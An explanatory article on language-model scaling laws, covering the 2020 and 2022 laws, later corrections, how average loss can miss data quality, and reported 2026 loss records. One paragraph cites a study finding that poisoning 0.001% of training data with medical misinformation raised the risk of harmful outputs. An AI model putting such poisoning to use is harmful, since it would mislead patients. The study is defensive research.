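# Scaling laws in machine learning: what they predict about performance and what they leave out of data quality

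## What a scaling law is and what "data quality" can mean

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs and used to predict how well a larger run will perform. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the formula predicts an average error from the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used in training. The modern study of these laws arguably began in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review*, when a group of researchers found the same kind of curve linking error to the amount of data in several fields. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential law for language models in 2020, and a group at DeepMind revised it in 2022. Developers have since cited these laws as a reason to collect ever more text. Critics object that a word count leaves out what the words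 mean, whom they represent and how the sources are mixed.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, using a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this step across the whole training set. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the answer. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a trained model as an approximator "of the data distribution". The model picks up whatever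 regularities the text has, which can include common mistakes.

Loss measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Researchers average the loss over a validation set, which is text they keep out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens. The average never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many towns could follow "she was born in". The part of the loss that no amount of scale removes is called the irreducible loss, E.

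Every token has the same weight in this average, so a comma counts as much as the dose of a drug. The only standard of correctness is the held-out text. If that text comes from the same websites as the training text, a model can lower its loss by predicting popular misconceptions as well as by predicting facts.

The standard symbols for the three inputs are N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model); D, the number of training tokens; and C, the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustments. For a run that uses each token once, this gives C ≈ 6ND. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take about a day and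 a half on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ per second. If the compute budget is fixed, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens.

### Power laws and diminishing returns

Scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For data, the usual form is L = E + A/D^b, where L is the loss, E is its floor, D is the amount of data, and A is a constant. The exponent b sets how fast the loss above the floor shrinks as D grows. In the invented curve below, the floor is 2 and the loss above it halves with every tenfold increase in data, so b is about 0.30.

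| Training tokens (D) | Excess above the floor | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 trillion | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The first step takes nine billion additional tokens and lowers the loss by 0.8. The last takes nine trillion and lowers it by 0.1, so an added token lowers the loss by 8,000 times less, on average, than in the first step. The benefit of more data depends on the exponent. Epoch AI notes that measured exponents are usually below 1/2, although theorists had often predicted 1 or 1/2. With an exponent of 1/2, ten times the data would cut the excess loss by more than two-thirds, compared with only about a fifth at 0.1.

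On a logarithmic axis, each multiplication by ten covers the same distance. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log(L − E) = log A − b log D, a straight line with slope −b. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in D moves one unit to the right and 0.30 down. Only the excess loss, L − E, gives a straight line; a plot of the total loss would bend and flatten as it approached the floor of 2. The floor therefore has to be estimated along with A and b, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in that estimate can distort the exponent.

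Scaling laws are practical because researchers can fit the line to cheap small runs and extend it to expensive large ones. Zhao describes a scaling law as an empirical regularity within a controlled family of experiments, which becomes useful when the architecture, training method, tokenizer, evaluation and data mixture (the share of the text that comes from each source, language or subject) stay comparable from run to run. A curve from such a family predicts what happens with more text of the same kind. The formula accounts for the amount of text but not its content.

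### The text behind the symbol D

Most large training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The nonprofit that maintains it, also called Common Crawl, publishes a new crawl about once a month. It says the November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of the archive. According to Common Crawl, more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from the archive.

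The archive is a sample of the web, and selection begins with the crawler, which prioritizes addresses near the core of the link network. Developers then filter the archive, removing documents by a rule or a classifier, and deduplicate it, removing exact or near copies. Both steps are meant to raise quality, but "quality" covers several properties, and data can have some without the others.

According to *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025), database specialists have long listed accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity as dimensions of data quality. Those lists suit orderly records collected for a purpose. For web text, *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) uses eleven measures in four groups: language quality, knowledge quality, difficulty of comprehension, and information quality, which covers factual correctness and completeness.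 Neither scheme has a separate category for harmful content or for the representation of different groups of people, though critics of large datasets care a great deal about both.

**Cleanness** is the simplest property. Web text contains garbled characters, leftover code and copies of the same page. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-type models on eight billion tokens of web text with random tokens mixed in, and measured loss on clean text. Loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Their explanation is that gibberish and real sentences do not share beginnings, so learning about one hardly interferes with predictions about the other. They also argue that noise may harm performance on tasks even where loss barely changes, but their results give this limited support. Across four text-classification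 tests, the model trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3% and the clean one 71.2%. A less uniform kind of noise lowered the average to 69.8%, but the drop disappeared when a slightly more flexible classifier was applied to the model's output.

Duplicates, by contrast, add to D without adding much information. If half of the 100 billion tokens in the invented example were copies that added no information, the loss would be about 2.49, the same as for 50 billion tokens, instead of 2.40. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that conventional laws predict loss well without repetition but become unreliable when text repeats.

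Subramanyam and colleagues observe that most existing laws remain "agnostic to quality", and they add cleanness to the formula by replacing the data term with B/(D^β Q^γ), where B, β and γ are constants to fit and Q is a number between 0 and 1. If 10% of the tokens are corrupt, Q is 0.9, and a lower Q has the same effect as a smaller D. They tested the formula by adding controlled amounts of noise to translation data and web text. This makes Q a reasonable measure of damage, but a fluent false sentence would still count as clean.

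Most developers now use "quality" to mean **information value**. A page that explains photosynthesis, for example, should teach a model more than a page of shopping links. Developers measure information value at scale with a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) examines the common method, in which developers train a classifier to tell a small set of trusted texts from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that score highest. A page scores well if it is likely under the trusted set and unlikely under the general crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on such selections. As the selection became stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, while loss on the trusted texts mostly fell at first and then climbed, in two cases to a level worse than with no filtering. Selecting for information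 value can therefore change loss noticeably, though not always in the direction that task scores suggest.

The classifiers' scores depend partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score rose under all three classifiers they tested, and for one widely used classifier it rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of about 0 to 5. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents scored 2 or less before rewriting and passed a threshold of 3 afterward. The choice of trusted texts also matters. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports a French test in which a classifier built on one definition of quality improved the model, while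 another, built on a "textbook quality" definition, left it level with the unfiltered baseline.

**Factual accuracy** has a much weaker connection with average loss. A false medical claim can be as fluent as a true one and often begins with the same words, so it directly affects the model's prediction where the two claims diverge, which may be at a single token. Suppose that one validation token in 100,000 is the decisive word in a medical statement, and that bad training text lowers the model's probability for the right word from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises by 4.5 nats, but the average over the whole set rises by only 0.000045, far too little to notice in a fitted curve. Such small proportions are plausible. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested the effect of deliberate misinformation in training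 data. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

**Harmful content**, such as slurs, incitement or pornography, is usually fluent language that a model can learn to predict much like any other text. Removing it from the training data may even raise the average loss slightly if the validation set still contains some. The loss doesn't measure whether a model will produce such text in use, so that has to be tested on its output.

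**The representation of groups and languages** can also have little effect on the average loss. If a language supplies 0.1% of the validation tokens and the loss on it worsens by one nat, the model typically gives the right token in that language only about a third of its former probability, but the overall loss rises by just 0.001. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its archive, and its director describes better coverage of overlooked languages as a growing part of its work (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*). But a filter can make representation worse even as it raises information value by its own measure. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers may discard good text in dialect, in colloquial language and in the speech of particular social groups.

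**The mixture of sources** can change average loss considerably, because loss depends on how closely the training text resembles the validation text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on a different kind of text from the training set was higher by a roughly constant amount, but fell along with loss on text like the training set. A single mixture can thus produce a smooth curve on many kinds of text, though changing the mixture can shift the curve. Other decisions can also change the mixture as a side effect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored pages from 26 subject areas and found that a filter for educational value strongly favours some subjects over others.

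This complicates the use of loss to measure ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across changes in scale and architecture, as long as the training data stay fixed. When the data differ, equal loss does not guarantee equal capabilities, so a developer comparing two training sets has to test the models on something besides loss.

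## Curves fitted to training runs: the laws of 2020 and 2022

In both OpenAI's scaling law of 2020 and DeepMind's of 2022, loss falls smoothly as models and training sets grow. But the laws led to conflicting advice for developers about which to enlarge, and researchers did not explain most of the conflict until 2024. Both groups kept the kind of text fixed in their main experiments to see the effect of its quantity, and neither set out to measure its quality.

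### The law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network that most language models use, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. To see the effect of data alone, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on training sets of different sizes, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. To see the effect of model size alone, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until each had nearly stopped improving. The results lay close to two power laws:

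L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) is the loss of a model large enough that only the data limits it, and L(N) is the loss of a model with more than enough data. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning, so only the exponents matter. For a given N, the loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of network depths and widths.

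Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or 0.936, a cut of about 6%. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2^(1/0.095), or roughly 1,500, times as much text, or a model about 9,000 times as large. The largest training set in the study was about 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and across that range the formula predicts that the loss falls from 4.05 to 2.09 nats, or by slightly less than half. Halving it again would take some 34 trillion tokens.

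These formulas set no lower limit on the loss, so they cannot hold indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must eventually flatten but saw no sign of it in their own runs.

In practice, a developer has a limited model and limited data at the same time. For this case the 2020 study gives a combined formula:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

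The constants differ slightly from those above because Kaplan and colleagues fitted them again on runs in which both N and D varied. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.37. Doubling the data lowers the loss by only about 1%, to 2.35, and unlimited data would lower it only to 2.32. The 6% gain from doubling the data is therefore a best case that applies only to a model with capacity to spare. As a rule of thumb, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, which occurs when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text.

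### More of the same text

Every training set in the 2020 study came from WebText2, which OpenAI built from web pages that Reddit users had linked to up to October 2018. OpenAI kept a page only if the link had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net approval, as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The resulting 20.3 million documents had therefore already been filtered for quality, based on Reddit users' votes.

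Kaplan and colleagues made smaller training sets by taking subsets of WebText2, so a set of two billion tokens had the same sources and karma threshold as one of 20 billion, and presumably much the same mixture of subjects. This is good experimental practice because any difference in loss then reflects quantity alone, but it limits what the exponent covers. The exponent of 0.095 describes how training on more pages that Reddit users approved of improves the prediction of other such pages. A developer who wanted 100 times as much text could not have found it under the same rule and would have had to lower the threshold or use other sources, and the curve includes no runs of that kind. Kaplan and colleagues themselves present the numerical values as results for WebText2.

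"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also reports loss on two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a sample of Common Crawl. Loss on these texts fell in parallel with loss on WebText2, the training data, at a roughly constant distance, though one caption describes the distance as growing very slowly. The loss on WebText2 was enough to predict the others, regardless of the network's depth or whether the loss came from a small model at the end of its training or a large one partway through.

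This result gave developers some reason to think that the gains were not limited to pages popular on Reddit. However, the experiment varied the test text but not the training text, so it doesn't show how the same models would have performed if trained on Wikipedia or unfiltered web pages. The parallel lines also track growth in the model, and there was no comparable test for growth in the dataset.

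A constant distance also means that larger models improve on unfamiliar text without closing the gap in loss with familiar text. If the loss on some kind of writing is 0.5 nats higher than on the training distribution, a model of any size on the curve typically gives the right token about 61% of the probability it would give it in familiar text.

### Dividing a compute budget

For a fixed compute budget, the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

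Kaplan and colleagues derived their rule for dividing compute between model size and training steps from the shape of the training curves. They modeled the loss during a run as the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with model size, with an exponent of 0.077, and one that shrinks with the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.76. They then held compute fixed and solved for the model size that gave the lowest loss. Because the second term shrinks much faster, a few more steps are usually enough, and most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. At the optimum, training stops while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

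"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". In its training runs, the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves the amount of data, D, to grow as C^0.27. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question with more than 400 runs. Their models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and their training sets from 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

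- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget formed a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point were too small, and those to the right had seen too little text.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

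All three estimates came out close to an even split, so that a developer who doubles the model should also double the data.

| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Growth in N for 1,000 times the compute | Growth in D for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |
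| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 30 times | 34 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 24 times | 42 times |

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the first of the 2022 estimates, a model of that size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion, about 12 times as many.

The fitted formula has become the standard form of the law:

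L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The term with A is the loss due to the limited size of the model, and the term with B is the loss due to the limited amount of training text.

The even split follows from the two exponents. Raising N by 1% takes the same extra compute as raising D by 1%, so at the best split both must lower the loss by the same amount, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal here, both powers are close to one half.

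Hoffmann and colleagues again kept the mix of text the same from run to run. It came from MassiveText, DeepMind's own collection: 45% from a set of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 10% from C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl), 4% from computer code and 1% from Wikipedia. They did repeat the fixed-budget analysis on two other datasets, and the exponents for N and D were 0.50 and 0.50 on C4 alone, and 0.53 and 0.47 on code alone. They took this to suggest that the result does not depend on the dataset, as long as no text repeats. That conclusion applies only to how fast N and D should grow. Two datasets can share the same best split and still produce models with very different losses and abilities, since E, A and B may all differ. Hoffmann and colleagues also expected, "speculatively", that larger datasets would help only if the data was high quality.

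### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new analysis implied that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The printed constants give the following predictions, with the terms rounded.

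| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size term (A/N^0.34) | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Data term (B/D^0.28) | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.993 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by about 0.03 nats, while its smaller training set raises it by about 0.09. The net difference is just under 0.06 nats, so Chinchilla would typically give the right token about 6% more probability.

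The real models differed in the predicted direction. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and it did better on most downstream tasks. But the gains on the Pile were uneven. Chinchilla's loss in bits per byte, a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, was about 3% lower on mathematics problems and 16% lower on old books from Project Gutenberg.

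Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in ways other than size and amount of training text. It used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer, and a training mixture with somewhat more books and code. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had some of the test passages in its training data. In a smaller experiment that avoided most of these problems, they trained two models with the same ratio of depth to width and a budget of 10²¹ operations each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, the optimal size under the 2020 law, and the other had 2.8 billion. The smaller model, which was trained on more text, finished with the lower loss.

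### Why the two laws disagreed

Most of the disagreement came from how the researchers counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers are called embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the parameter count N because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

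Whether embedding parameters are counted matters much more for small models than for large ones. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula for the number of embedding parameters to DeepMind's models. It implies that a model with one billion other parameters has about 47 million embedding parameters, less than 5% of the total. A model with one million other parameters has 4.7 million, more than four-fifths of the total. From the smaller model to the larger, the count without embeddings grows 1,000-fold, while the full count grows only about 180-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore exaggerates how fast models grow, and many of the 2020 models were small enough for this to distort the fit.

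Pearce and Song tested the explanation by assuming that the 2022 formula was true. They rewrote it without embedding parameters, simulated 20 models across the size range of the 2020 study, and fitted the best model size in the same way. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the 2022 constants they used, close to the 0.73 of 2020. They also trained five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they didn't, which is strong evidence for the explanation because only the counting differed.

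Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different explanation, based on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. In the 2020 study, every model had the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, which ran for about 130 billion tokens. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to end at that point, because the learning rate has not yet come down. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look worse than it was, and that it contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than datasets.

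Later tests gave this explanation little support. Pearce and Song found an exponent of 0.46 with a single schedule for each model and 0.49 with several schedules of different lengths. The effect was small and in the opposite direction from what DeepMind had expected. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) also found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to the 2022 result.

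Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 law and then corrected it. They traced its disagreement with the 2022 law to three causes. First, Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the model's last layer, which, like the embeddings, matters most in small models. Second, they had used 3,000 steps of warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from zero, for models of every size. This was too long for the small models and made them look less efficient than they were. Third, the best optimizer settings change with model size. After Porian and colleagues corrected for all three, their results agreed closely with the 2022 law.

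Differences in the data may also explain some of the gap between the results on WebText2 and MassiveText, but probably not much. Pearce and Song cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that cleaner text favours larger models over longer training. However, Porian and colleagues closed the gap without changing the text, in experiments on two web datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

The two laws also give different exponents for how fast loss falls as compute grows, about 0.05 in the 2020 law and between 0.15 and 0.18 in the 2022 law. These aren't directly comparable because, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out, the 2022 exponent applies only to the loss above the floor, while the 2020 exponent applies to the whole loss. With a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute lowers a small model's loss by 13%,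 from 3.00 to 2.60, but lowers the loss of a model like Chinchilla by less than 3%, from 1.97 to 1.92. A curve without a floor can therefore fit small models well and still overestimate how much more compute will improve large ones.

### Corrections to the 2022 law

DeepMind's published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each point. They then refitted the formula without five runs that used very little data for their model size, and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. DeepMind's constants fitted the same points much less well.

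They identified two reasons. DeepMind had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The early stop also explained why the published uncertainty range for the split was too narrow. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

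The correction supports the main recommendation of the 2022 study. The fitted formula had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20 and its other two estimates were also close to 20. With the new constants, all three methods give roughly that number. But the correction also changes how much a developer can expect from more data. The predicted losses become 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher, which shrinks the gap between them by more than half. Limited data now accounts for just under half of Chinchilla's loss above the floor, down from about two-thirds with the printed constants.

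Doubling Chinchilla's training set to 2.8 trillion tokens would lower its predicted loss by 0.017, or less than 1%. The 2020 law predicts a drop of about 6% for a doubling when data is the only limit. It would take 1,500 times the data to halve the loss under that law. Under the 2022 law, a model as good as Chinchilla could never halve its loss, because half its loss is far below the minimum that law allows.

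A small difference in loss can still correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the corrected formula, a run with 20 tokens per parameter could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly compares the 2020 and 2022 recommendations, changing only the split between N and D. Such calculations assume that the 2022 formula is true, so they can't be evidence for it.

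The corrected constants are uncertain, especially those for data. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five runs they had left out, B rose to about 12,500. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ operations, that range corresponds to training sets of about 8 trillion to 26 trillion tokens.

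Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts DeepMind listed for its 50 models differed from those a standard formula gives for networks of the stated dimensions. The discrepancy averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%, but the constants hardly changed and the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

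Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every parameter count by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it steady as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million per model, had a larger effect. The fitted exponent for N ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with compute. This resembles the error of leaving out embeddings, which also removes a larger share of a small model than of a large one. They conclude that developers can still rely on the 2022 recommendation. But they changed only the parameter counts, not the number of training tokens or the text, so they did not test whether the law holds when data quality changes.

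### How far the curves extend

The 2020 laws conflict when extended to much larger runs. Under the rule for efficient training, the amount of data D grows with compute C as C^0.27, but avoiding overfitting requires D to grow as C^0.54. If both trends continued, the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the available data allowed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point. Gopher's training used about two-thirds of that compute, an amount that seemed remote in 2020.

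"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also suggested that the loss at the crossing point, about 1.7 nats, might be the true unpredictability of language. The 2022 law has a similar floor of 1.69. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two studies used different vocabularies and text, and the corrected floor is 1.82.

The 2022 curves also bend. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest runs on the frontier of lowest loss, the lines had different slopes. They took this as a sign that even their law may recommend models that are too large at high compute budgets. They had only two comparable runs at Gopher's scale and did not test intermediate sizes.

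Some of the uncertainty comes from the fitting itself. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed published scaling laws and found that researchers use different equations, training setups and fitting methods. Each choice can change the law, including the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

There is also no accepted theory for deciding which choices are right. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that without it, it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They singled out the effect of adding data to a very large model as still mysterious.

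## From lower loss to greater ability: the record of released models

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 predict loss, but users care about what a model can do, such as repairing a program or answering a medical question correctly. To forecast these abilities before an expensive training run, a developer has to make two predictions in sequence. The developer first predicts loss from compute, using a formula fitted to small runs, and then predicts the score on a downstream task from that loss, using a curve fitted to models already tested. Any error in the first prediction carries over into the second.

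### Where each step can fail

The first prediction holds only if the large run uses much the same methods and text as the small ones, and companies change both between releases. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 law, is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses how well different measures track ability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so fast that training compute is now a much poorer guide to ability than loss is. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. When methods improve this quickly, a compute curve fitted to older methods predicts too high a loss for models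 trained with newer ones.

A smooth fall in loss can come with an abrupt change in a test score. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets all 20 of its tokens right. With an average loss of 0.4 nats per token, the chance of a fully correct answer is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Halving the loss to 0.2 raises the chance to 2%, and two more halvings raise it to 14% and then 37%. A researcher who had tested only the weakest of these models would have seen a score near zero and had little reason to expect the later gains.

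Researchers call abilities that appear this way "emergent". Scores can also get worse as loss falls, for instance when the most likely continuation of a question is a popular misconception. On some tasks, scores drop and then recover.

### How often task scores follow a line

*Small-Scale Experiments* describes attempts to fit scaling laws to task scores as a mixed success. These fits face every difficulty of fitting a law for loss, plus others from the later training stages and the tests. Several groups, including Gadre and colleagues in work first released in 2024, therefore predicted scores from loss instead of from compute and data.

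Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined existing data on such laws in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Earlier researchers had reported that scores follow a straight line against loss after a suitable change of scale, but Lourie and colleagues found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The remaining 61% may still follow a regular curve, such as one with a bend, but a developer who has results only from small models may have no data beyond the bend.

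Some of the irregularity comes from the scoring. In the 20-token example, the average probability of the right token would have risen steadily while the all-or-nothing score stayed near zero. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that well-chosen metrics remove only part of the problem.

The 39% figure is compatible with the evidence in *Small-Scale Experiments* from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they use different tokenizers. Even when two models with the same loss have the same score, we may not know what score a lower loss would bring.

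### The loss records of late 2026

Developers rarely publish the loss of their commercial models. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's chart is the loss.

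*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. These were base models, which have been through pretraining (next-token prediction on a large body of text) but none of the later stages. Members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team had already explained, in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, that the codebase makes a good held-out set because the company knows the code is not public.

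GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. In nats, these losses mean the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 is recent. Cotra and colleagues, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's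 progress in that period came from later stages of training.

Anthropic published its own record on 4 December 2026. The table gives some of the losses from both companies and also scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The figures come from reporting by 机器之心.

| Model | Loss, on the company's own scale | Capability score |
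|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
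| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

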